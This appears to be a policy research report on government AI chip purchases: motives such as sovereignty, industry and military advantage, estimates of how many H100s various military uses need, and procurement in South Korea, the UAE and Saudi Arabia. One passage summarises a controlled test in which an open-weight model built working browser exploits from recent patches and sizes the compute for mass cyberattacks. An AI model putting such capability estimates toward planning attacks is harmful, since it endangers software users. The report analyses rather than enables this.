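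Brinsa (2026), in *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign*, suggests asking what would still run after a foreign supplier refused to help. Installed chips would keep running, at least for a while, whereas a cloud company can suspend an account remotely in minutes. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order is possible. A state that wanted to take away chips in a foreign government's own building would have to seize them, or disable them through a hidden feature or a software licence that needs renewal.

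The supplying state can much more easily block what comes after a sale. It can refuse a licence for the next shipment and stop software updates and repairs, so that the stock runs down as parts fail. *AI Sovereignty*, by Clancy and Naugle (2026), compares AI with air power. A country that borrows an aircraft carrier can lose the use of it altogether, while one that buys foreign aircraft still relies on a foreign supplier but can at least keep flying them until the spare parts run out.

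A government with its own chips also needs a model to run on them. If the model is proprietary, its developer can withdraw it, or withhold updates until it falls behind. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are safer in this respect because the developer cannot take back copies already on a government's servers. Some states train their own models, which CNAS attributes partly to fear of being cut off. It finds that models trained from scratch now make up about 40% of sovereign model projects, though all of them are far behind the best systems.

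Local ownership and operation also offer some protection against foreign demands for data, since such demands usually go to the company that runs the machines. They don't protect against physical attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Owning chips mainly gives a government more time to respond to a disruption, and a government that wants as much time as possible would also pay for spare parts, its own engineers and a second supplier.

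### Industry, science and language

Many governments buy chips in the hope of economic growth. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister since 2025, said that a partnership with AMD, an American chip designer, would advance "national competitiveness" and create economic opportunities. Under a plan described in Financial News' *To Nurture a Korean Nvidia, Strengthen Semiconductor Fundamentals First* (2025), the state gives schools and research centres free GPU time and charges companies 5–10% of the market price.

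Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments shouldn't spend scarce public money on an industry that is already lucrative. They modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that a one-year delay would cut the lifetime value of an American one, roughly $10 billion, by about $550 million, a bigger loss than if electricity prices doubled. A government that wants data centres would do better to speed up permits and grid connections. This is a good argument against subsidising the companies that build data centres, but a weaker one against South Korea's programme, which subsidises users who might otherwise have no access to computing power.

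Supporting science is a closely related motive. When South Korea offered its first batch of GPUs, applicants asked for 13,712 and the ministry granted 4,224, of which 2,624 went to academia, according to Digital Today. But requests for free or nearly free chips exaggerate the need, and the low usage later in the year suggests that some applicants asked for more than they could use.

Governments also want models that work well in the national language, because foreign companies train theirs mostly on data in other languages. The Netherlands is spending about $15 million on a Dutch model, GPT-NL, and training it on a public supercomputer, according to Lawfare. But most states get a usable model for much less by adapting an open-weight one.

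Even training a language model from scratch takes fewer chips than some governments are buying. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained the Korean-language model A.X K1 as part of a government programme. It used 1,024 to 1,536 of its own H200 GPUs for about 73 days. The larger number equals 15% of the number of GPUs the government secured in 2025. Wanting a model in the national language can't alone explain a stock of 10,000 chips, unless the state is backing several such models at once.

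### How far did Nvidia create the demand?

Nvidia has promoted national ownership of AI since at least November 2023, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference that every country needed to build "their sovereign AI". The company made this a formal sales programme in February 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and Nvidia "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the term. They put Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue at roughly $30 billion, 14% of its total. They also found 25 countries where it had led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made data centres that it can in some cases deliver within 90 days.

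Nvidia has a clear reason to look for new customers, because its largest ones, the American cloud companies, are designing their own chips. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company published a five-part national AI strategy for governments, which included building locally owned AI factories. The Economist, in *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, accepts that these projects may protect sensitive information and widen access, but thinks many risk wasting vast sums.

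The timing fits the idea that Nvidia stimulated demand. CNAS found that infrastructure and model projects grew at similar rates until mid-2024, when infrastructure projects pulled ahead. But AI was also improving quickly then, and governments had seen the United States tighten its export controls. China is building up domestic computing even though Nvidia's official exports there have paused. Nvidia probably had more influence on what governments bought, and how soon, than on whether they wanted computing at all, so some purchases may reflect its sales campaign more than a state's strategy.

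### Bargaining power, alliances and the Compute Coalition

Computing capacity can give a country bargaining power. According to Wong's *A Sovereign AI Strategy Has Become a National Imperative*, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that great powers were coercing their trading partners, and urged like-minded countries to build AI together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country hosting even a few per cent of the world's AI capacity could gain leverage like that of an oil exporter, if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines off.

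Few governments are in that position. South Korea's 2025 purchase was less than 0.2% of the world total, and a country that hosts somebody else's chips would lose tax revenue and future investment if it carried out the threat. Suppliers also gain leverage. The United States agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and Egan recommends more such partnerships to draw undecided countries "into the U.S. orbit". Large imports of American chips may therefore indicate alignment with Washington as much as independence.

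*The Compute Coalition* is the most developed proposal for sharing the effort. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its grid is short of power, local opposition to data centres is growing, and many foreign customers will need computing nearby or under their own data laws. They think the Gulf states can help but are too risky to rely on, because they have close ties to China and Iran has already attacked data centres there. The Gulf states also generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity between them in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States.

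The proposed coalition is a network of democracies with no formal organisation. Members would pool sites, electricity, capital and supply chains. They would fast-track one another's data centre investments, invest together in critical minerals, and share safety research and reports of AI incidents. With its allies and India, the United States would have nearly three times the electricity it generates alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect a clear lead for democracies to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

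The plan would put more data centres on allied soil, but it doesn't create a common reserve of chips or give any member a right to computing time in an emergency, so it doesn't fully protect a government worried about being cut off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied doubts about American reliability understandable, but they consider American technology and leadership indispensable. An ally that fears being cut off by Washington itself would still want some machines under its own control.

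### Prestige and military advantage

Choi Sang-mok, who announced South Korea's plan, hoped it would help make the country "one of the world's top three AI powerhouses", Silicon UK reported. Lecornu (2024), then France's armed forces minister, promised the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe and said it would help make France a credible and independent power in the field. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because almost any government will boast about an expensive machine, whatever it bought the machine for. Prestige is a better explanation when little follows the announcement. In June 2025, the European Union received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "gigafactories", data centres of about 100,000 AI chips each. A year later, nobody had started building, though slow procedure could explain that as well as prestige does.

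Officials also say openly that they want a military advantage. Lecornu has said that the French army must make its mark in AI or fall behind, according to the record of a French National Assembly hearing, which also mentions a plan to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US government predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits".

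In Clancy and Naugle's diagram of causes and effects, more computing capacity gives a state more national power. A rival's gains prompt the state to invest, and the rival responds by investing too or by trying to damage the state's data centres. But Clancy and Naugle assume the link from computing to power, and their model is not yet based on data. They also include skilled staff, electricity and water as limits on growth, and a defence ministry short of any of these would gain little from more chips.

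### What each motive would look like from outside

The table lists what an observer would expect to see if each motive were the main one. These expectations come from the reasoning above, and analysts have not tested them systematically.

| Motive | Who buys | Where the chips sit | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply in a shortage | A ministry that runs public computing, even at high prices | Any site with power, or a cloud with guaranteed capacity | Public bodies first, then users whom high prices shut out |
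| Secret data | Any agency with confidential files | A guarded site, often cut off from the internet | Cleared staff only |
| Protection against being cut off | The state or a domestic company, from several suppliers | At home, with spare parts and local engineers | Essential services, running models stored on site |
| Industrial growth | An economy or science ministry, often with companies | Commercial data centres | Companies, at subsidised prices |
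| Science and language | A research ministry, university or public institute | Academic computing centres | Researchers, through open calls |
| Bargaining and alliance | A state-backed investor with a foreign partner | Very large sites near cheap power | Foreign customers, under deals between governments |
| Prestige | A government seeking a high ranking | One showpiece site | Few people, long after the opening |
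| Military advantage | A defence ministry or its contractor | Military sites, or commercial ones under contract | Armed forces, spy agencies and weapons developers |

A single purchase can fit several rows. Asgard fits those for secret data and military advantage, and French ministers have also cited independence and prestige. South Korea's GPUs are housed at commercial cloud companies and serve mostly universities and businesses, so they best fit industry and science. Yet *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, also lists less reliance on overseas resources as an aim. The users can also change. Digital Today reports that the South Korean ministry plans to monitor how recipients use their GPUs and to reclaim and redistribute some of them, so chips bought for one purpose could later serve another without a new purchase that outsiders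 could notice.

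## How many chips do military uses of AI need?

Two H100s can run a language model that summarises intelligence reports, while training one of today's most advanced models takes roughly 300,000. Most military uses of AI need a number near the bottom of that range, so the size of a government's stock is a poor guide to what its armed forces can do. Past a certain point, a better model, more recent intelligence or a faster link to the people who act on it helps more than extra chips.

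### Running a language model

A model's size sets the minimum number of chips. Its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, have to fit in the chips' memory:

memory for the parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so two are enough. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) each, it needs 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a standard server of eight H100s. An operator could use two such servers, sixteen H100s in total (the number in one Chinese military request), or a single server of H200s, which have 141 GB each.

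The chips also need memory for the text being processed. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips store intermediate results for every token. In a common design for a 70-billion-parameter model, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token. Two H100s have 20 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 60,000 tokens, or about 45,000 English words, shared among all users. A few analysts with long files would fill that quickly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) names memory capacity as one of the main hardware limits on large models, along with computing efficiency and the speed of the links between chips.

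Beyond the minimum, the number of chips depends on how much text the users get through:

chips = tokens per day ÷ tokens one chip can process per day.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek on 96 H100 chips. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. That is about 565 million input tokens or 241 million output tokens per chip per day.

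DeepSeek's public service provides a check under real conditions. According to figures reposted by the cloud company Atlas Cloud, it processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours in February 2025. It used an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, so each chip handled about 428 million tokens per day. That total includes 342 billion input tokens that the service had already processed and whose results it could reuse. Without them, the figure is 239 million.

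These rates can change. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* notes that the cost falls if users accept slower answers, so a headquarters that needs immediate replies must have more chips for the same work. Better software also lets an army get more from the chips it already has. SemiAnalysis tracked a newer model, DeepSeek V4, for six weeks after its release and recorded repeated gains as engineers tuned the programs that run it.

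### Maven and the demand for inference

One of the few public figures for wartime use comes from the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. Maven combines video, satellite images and intelligence reports on a digital map, and can draft summaries and possible courses of action. By March 2026 every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

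Maven's daily use reached about 20 billion tokens during the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). By the outlet's figures, that equals the daily use of 80,000 people who write code with AI all day. At the speeds LMSYS measured, reading that many tokens in a day would take 35 H100s, and writing them would take 83. DeepSeek's figures give a range of 47 to 84 chips. A few dozen chips might therefore have handled Maven's language-model work on the busiest day of the campaign.

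This is a lower limit because it assumes an even load all day and a model that takes no more computing per token than DeepSeek's, and it leaves out image recognition. Secret and unclassified networks also can't share machines, so each needs enough for its own busiest hour, plus spares. Multiplying by ten to allow for all this gives 350 to 840 chips, though the factor of ten is a guess.

Peak daily use also rose by 4,425%, or about 45-fold, which implies an earlier peak of around 440 million tokens, few enough for a single server to handle. A military with only enough chips for peacetime would have run short within weeks, but buying enough for the war would have meant leaving most of them idle beforehand. Low use is therefore weak evidence that a military bought too many chips.

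In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million because it expected more military users over four years, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The contract is for software, so outsiders can't convert that ceiling into a number of chips. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" He was looking for more capacity at every classification level. Stanley has reason to stress the shortage because he needs the money, but the 45-fold jump makes his worry credible.

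### Agents that run for hours

AI agents could push demand much higher, because a person asks a question and stops to read the answer, whereas an agent can work all night. DeepSeek's service wrote 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. At 21 a second, its 168 billion output tokens equal about 93,000 users receiving text without a pause, or 51 for each chip. On that basis:

1,000 agents ÷ 51 ≈ 20 chips

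100,000 agents ÷ 51 ≈ 2,000 chips

1,000,000 agents ÷ 51 ≈ 20,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world is similar in scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit at nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. At 51 agents per chip, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026 could have run about 770 million agents, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since.

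Long tasks would reduce the number of agents each chip can run. An agent that has read 100,000 tokens of logs and reports takes up 33 GB in the 70-billion-parameter design above, nearly half an H100's memory. DeepSeek's models store less per token, but the memory needed still grows with every document the agent keeps in context. If long tasks and a larger model cut the number of agents per chip to five, 100,000 agents would need 20,000 chips. Among the uses that involve only running a model, running agents is the most likely to justify a large government fleet, though it is unclear whether any military has work for 100,000 of them.

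### Cyber operations, targets and drones

A single cyberattack can need very little computing. Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could use security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, $1,000 buys 500 chip-hours, or about 31 hours on sixteen chips. Building attacks on a thousand such targets in a month would take around 700 chips.

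That was a controlled test, and the fixes showed the model where to look. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems is harder, and the choice of model may matter more there than the number of chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rates it as potentially able to find such flaws without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so a state outside that group could own 10,000 chips and still lack the best model to run on them.

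Target identification in images needs less computing than language work because the models are much smaller. Maven began as a program for spotting possible targets in hours of drone video. A detection model with 50 million parameters, a common size, takes up 0.1 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If one chip can check 1,000 frames a second and each drone sends ten frames a second, ten chips could process the video from 1,000 drones. Getting the video to the chips over a crowded or jammed radio network would probably be harder.

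For the same reason, a drone that has to steer itself or recognise a target after losing its radio link carries its own small processor. A data-centre chip that draws 1,000 watts is useless for this, so counting H100s is almost no help in estimating the size of a drone force. Larger chips are useful for training the drone's software in simulated flights beforehand, and possibly for coordinating many aircraft from the ground. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found a Chinese military request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Tracking 80 aircraft is mainly a communications and planning problem, and a few servers could plausibly do the computing.

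### Nuclear simulation and high-precision arithmetic

Simulating a nuclear weapon is a different kind of computing. The program divides the device into millions of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each one at each tiny step of time. Every step starts from the previous step's results, so rounding errors can build up until the answer is wrong. Physicists therefore mostly use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits.

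AI models tolerate much rougher arithmetic than simulations do, because each output combines many values and small errors tend to cancel out. In one common 8-bit format, the next number after 16 is 18. A language model can work with that, but a simulation that kept adding 1 would get stuck at 16, because 17 would be rounded back down.

Chip designers have to divide a limited area of silicon between low-precision and high-precision arithmetic, and recent AI chips favour low precision. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and at most 67 trillion 64-bit ones. The newer B300 performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations but only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit ones, a fiftieth of the H100's figure. Because the H100-equivalent counts 8-bit operations, it would rank the B300 well above the H100 even for a weapons laboratory that needs 64-bit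 arithmetic and would get far less from the B300.

The type of chip is therefore a better clue than the number of chips. A government that wanted machines mainly for weapons simulation would be unlikely to choose B300s, the chips South Korea offered to researchers in October 2026. The clue isn't conclusive, because programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic with many low-precision operations, and laboratories also use AI models to approximate their simulations quickly.

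The number of chips needed to simulate nuclear weapons depends on how much detail the physicists want. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore uses for this work, had roughly the capacity of 44,000 H100s, judging by its performance relative to Colossus. Weapons designers worked with far less computing power for decades. ASCI White, the laboratory's leading machine in 2000, had a peak speed of about 12 trillion 64-bit operations a second, less than that of one H100, though it had far more memory. A state with few chips could therefore still have a weapons programme, though more chips would let it run finer simulations more often.

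### A frontier model on a government computer

Venado, the Los Alamos machine in Lehane's letter, shows how a government can use a frontier model without training one. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each joining an ordinary processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the machine opened in 2024, moved to a classified network in 2025, and was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model by August of that year. Researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories share it. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of this kind.

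o3 runs on at most 2,560 chips, but outsiders can't calculate the number because OpenAI does not publish the model's size. A few thousand chips were therefore enough to serve three weapons laboratories, even though the machine also does other work.

Venado also shows why it is risky to infer intentions from hardware. In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, disease and the electricity grid. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, as it had always planned, with the same number of chips. Its tasks there include work on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

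### Training a frontier model

A state that can't obtain a frontier model from a company, or doesn't trust one, would have to train its own. The number of chips follows from a simple formula:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on paper. In training it achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. A training run of 5×10^26 operations would then need

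5×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 160,000 H100s.

The largest known models have since passed that size. In December 2026, the highest estimate on Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, was about 9.4×10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. The same calculation for that model gives about 300,000 H100s.

This result fits what is known about Astra's hardware. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so 300,000 H100s equal 120,000 of them. The agreement may be partly circular, because Epoch AI may estimate a model's operations from its hardware when the developer doesn't publish enough detail to count them, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Even Epoch AI's most confident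 estimates could be off by a factor of three, which here would mean anything from 100,000 to 900,000 H100s.

A government with fewer chips could train for longer, but if the run took too long, its model would be outdated when it was finished. South Korea's 10,104 GPUs amount to about 22,000 H100-equivalents, and a training run the size of Astra's would occupy all of them for nearly three and a half years. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, the leading models would use more than a hundred times as much computation by the time the South Korean one was ready.

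Developing a model also takes more computing than the final training run. AI companies use a lot of their computing on experiments to find which training methods work best before they commit to a large run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together. That would be roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A state with no paying customers could manage with fewer, but if it had to discover the methods itself, it would probably need several times as many chips as the final run.

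Training a model somewhat behind the frontier takes far fewer chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and SK Telecom used at most 1,536 H200s for its Korean model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could train more than 20 models the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, each month. Adapting an existing open-weight model to military documents takes even less computing power.

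### From a few dozen chips to a national fleet

The table ranks the main uses by the number of H100s each would need. Most of the figures are rough and could be several times too high or too low.

| Use | H100s needed | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Steering drones in flight | Almost none | Small processors on board |
| Language model for a small staff | 2–16 | Size of the model |
| Spotting targets in 1,000 video feeds | About 10 | Frames checked per second |
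| Attack on one recently patched program | 16 for about 31 hours | Difficulty of the target |
| Language models on Maven's busiest day | 35–84, or several hundred with a margin | Users, peaks and separate networks |
| Attacks on 1,000 such programs in a month | About 700 | Number of targets |
| Training a model behind the frontier | 1,000–2,000 | Size of the model and length of the run |
| 100,000 agents working without a break | 2,000–20,000 | Length of the tasks |
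| Highly detailed nuclear simulation | Thousands to tens of thousands | Detail, and speed at 64 bits |
| Training a frontier model | About 300,000 for 90 days | Total operations |

A few dozen chips can support a headquarters' language model, a target-recognition system or a small cyber team. Running large numbers of agents, simulating weapons in detail or training a respectable national model takes thousands. Only training frontier models requires a national-scale fleet of chips, and so far private companies own or rent the fleets used for it.

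The military uses that need the fewest chips are also the hardest to detect from outside. Methods that rely on public information can miss a data centre with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for most of the uses in the table. A stockpile of 300,000 H100s would be easier to detect because it would draw around 600 megawatts. A government that publicly buys 10,000 chips therefore has enough for almost any military use short of frontier training, but it could already have had enough for many of those uses without outsiders knowing.

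## How do countries outside the United States and China build up their supply?

Governments outside the United States and China acquire AI chips in five main ways. They buy them outright, subsidise a national computing centre, rent from cloud companies, negotiate an import quota with Washington, or order through a state-backed company. Many combine several of these. In every case, the announced totals far exceed the number of chips in operation, so an observer who relies on announcements can overestimate a country's supply several times over.

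### Buying outright in South Korea

South Korea's science ministry pays for GPUs that cloud companies order, install in their own data centres and run for users the ministry selects. It has done this twice, in 2025 and 2026.

The second round took three months from tender to award. In March 2026 the ministry invited bids, this time from foreign companies as well as Korean ones (최, 2026, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*). In May, after checking documents and visiting sites, it picked three companies and began negotiating how many chips they could supply within the budget (최, 2026, *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*). It announced the result on 8 June. The total is 9,704 GPUs, made up of 7,688 B300s and 2,016 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). Naver Cloud will install 4,120, Samsung SDS 3,024 and Elice Group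 2,560.

The South Korean government set its budget first, so the number of chips it could buy depended on the price. In 2025, it spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs. In 2026, it spent 2.08 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) on 9,704, so spending rose by 39% while the number of chips fell by 25%. The ministry blamed the price of memory and storage, though it also chose more powerful chips. The fall in the number of chips therefore doesn't show that South Korea was slowing down.

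The 13,000 figure is also higher than the 10,104 GPUs that the ministry allocated from the 2025 round. The cloud companies can probably use the other 2,900 or so for their own business.

In October, the ministry lent out 480 B300s, the first from the 2026 order. They reached users more than seven months after the tender, and regular service starts in 2027, according to 최's report on the B300 trial.

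### How many of South Korea's chips are running?

In October 2025, Nvidia announced more than 260,000 GPUs for South Korea, four-fifths of them for companies. Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group were to get 50,000 each and Naver Cloud 60,000, for work such as chip manufacturing and self-driving cars. The government was to get about 50,000, though Nvidia wrote "over 50,000" in the summary of its press release and "up to 50,000" further down. Nvidia has until 2030 to supply all the GPUs.

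The South Korean government plans to buy 35,000 of its 50,000 Nvidia chips directly and get the other 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center, according to Nam (2026), *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*. In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had secured computing capacity equal to about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027.

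The 2025 purchase comes to fewer than 10,104 B200-equivalents, because some of those chips are weaker H200s. Bae's figure must therefore include the 2026 order. Most of that order had not yet reached users, so "secured" can't mean installed here.

The early-2027 date also looks optimistic. The national centre won't be finished until 2028, although some of its capacity will be available earlier at another site. 남 and 한 report that the ministry's proposed 2027 budget for AI computing is 3.85 trillion won. At the 2026 price of about 214 million won per GPU, the whole budget would buy at most 18,000, and some of it has to go to renting chips. The ministry could reach its target more easily by counting in B200-equivalents, since each newer chip would then count as more than one.

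By November 2026, the government had ordered 19,808 of its 50,000 chips, counted as physical units, and at least 10,584 had reached users. About 5,200 of the first 10,104 were in use in September, based on the 51.8% usage rate that Telecompaper relayed.

South Korean officials give different accounts of how the same government GPUs are being used. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said in November that the first 10,000 had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Another ministry official told 남 and 한 that practically all of the state's own GPUs had been assigned to users, though a chip might be idle between experiments. Both accounts can be true if "in use" means assigned to a user. A lack of skilled staff may explain some of the idle time. In a 2023 survey, 2,354 South Korean companies with AI businesses rated the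 shortage of AI workers 4.25 out of 5 as a difficulty and the shortage of computing power 3.62.

Among the main users are three teams building Korean language models, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that the state is lending them GPUs for the second half of 2026, apparently about 1,000 for each team. The ministry values this at 40 billion won per team at rental prices, which gives

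40 billion won ÷ (1,000 GPUs × 4,380 hours) ≈ 9,100 won, or about $6.80, per GPU-hour.

An hour of useful work on a state-owned chip costs about $5.60 at the September level of use, excluding electricity and staff. On these figures, owning its chips makes little financial difference to South Korea.

The delivery of the rest of the 260,000 chips depends partly on Nvidia honoring its commitment. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's supply-chain deals were handshake agreements and that some would be lost. Musk did not single out South Korea, and the ministry says Nvidia has reconfirmed the plan. Nvidia has also strengthened its ties with Naver, a Korean partner whose cloud company is installing the largest share of the 2026 order. Nam reports that Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won for 4.13% of Naver.

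### Subsidising a national computing centre

In a subsidised computing centre, the state provides part of the money and private companies build and run the machines. South Korea is taking this approach at Haenam, in the south-west. Two tenders in 2025, under which public bodies would hold 51% of the operating company, drew no bidders. The government then offered private investors a majority, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder.

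Samsung SDS is now the largest shareholder in the operating company. *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026) puts the cost at 2.5 trillion won or more over five years, for a two-storey building with a 40-megawatt power supply and 15,000 AI chips. Even including the building, that is about 167 million won per chip, less than the ministry paid per GPU in 2026. The budget may therefore prove too small, unless cheaper Korean-made processors fill part of the centre.

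Korean chips would reduce South Korea's dependence on Nvidia, and the centre will have a zone for testing them. So far the state has lent them out in small numbers. Of the 201 it allocated in 2025, 26 had got as far as running a model for users, according to 남 and 한.

The state's investment mainly buys cheap access for others, and the government plans vouchers and discounts for users that struggle to get computing elsewhere. In 2027, before the Haenam building is ready, Samsung SDS will provide some of the capacity from one of its existing data centres, so satellite images of Haenam would give no sign of those chips.

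### Renting

South Korea also rents GPUs from private cloud companies and provides them to industry. The programme is small, with 620 GPUs in 2025 and 478 in 2026. The finding that more than 70% of state-supported GPUs ran at less than half capacity comes from this rented pool, not from the 10,104 GPUs the state bought.

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the UAE, rents on a bigger scale. Its Department of Government Enablement uses a cloud that the American company Oracle runs inside the emirate, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to CNAS. The stated aim is to make Abu Dhabi's government fully "AI-native" by 2027 while keeping sensitive data in the emirate. Renting lets a government get a working system quickly because the provider already has the staff and software. But Oracle is subject to American law, so the arrangement protects Abu Dhabi better against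 a chip shortage than against a dispute with Washington.

### An import quota from Washington: the UAE

Countries that want hundreds of thousands of advanced chips usually need the American government's agreement as well as Nvidia's. The UAE's deal went through several stages, each with a different number of chips.

Under the outline agreement of May 2025, a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE, Reuters reported at the time. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

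The United States then licensed exports in smaller amounts. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE, and licences to bring in the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so Microsoft had about 7,000 H100-equivalents installed and approval for another 19,000. Later that month the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

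In July 2026 the United States loosened its controls on the UAE much further, allowing Emirati AI companies to buy freely from Nvidia and other suppliers. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the wider access to AI chips as a reward for the UAE's help in the American war against Iran, and ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report to the same effect. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, calls the change an upgrade of the country's export-control status and expects it to speed up energy, space and infrastructure projects too.

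The largest site for these chips is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The first 200 megawatts were due to operate in 2026. By December, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for this first phase, but Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only then entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation.

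The power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips the buildings can hold. South Korea's national centre allows 40 megawatts for 15,000 chips, or about 2.7 kilowatts each. At that rate,

200 megawatts ÷ 2.7 kilowatts ≈ 75,000 chips

500,000 chips × 2.7 kilowatts ≈ 1,300 megawatts.

The UAE would have to add more than all of Stargate UAE every year to use its full quota. Now that Washington has relaxed its rules, construction and electricity may limit the UAE's chip stock more than export licences do.

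### State-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia buys chips through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. The fund supplies capital, Humain orders chips and builds data centres, and customers at home and abroad pay for the computing. Such a company can borrow and take on foreign partners more easily than a ministry can.

In May 2025, Humain placed its first order, for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In November 2025 it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States. That month the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips, about 6% of the planned maximum, on the same conditions it set for G42. It is unclear how many chips Humain has installed since then.

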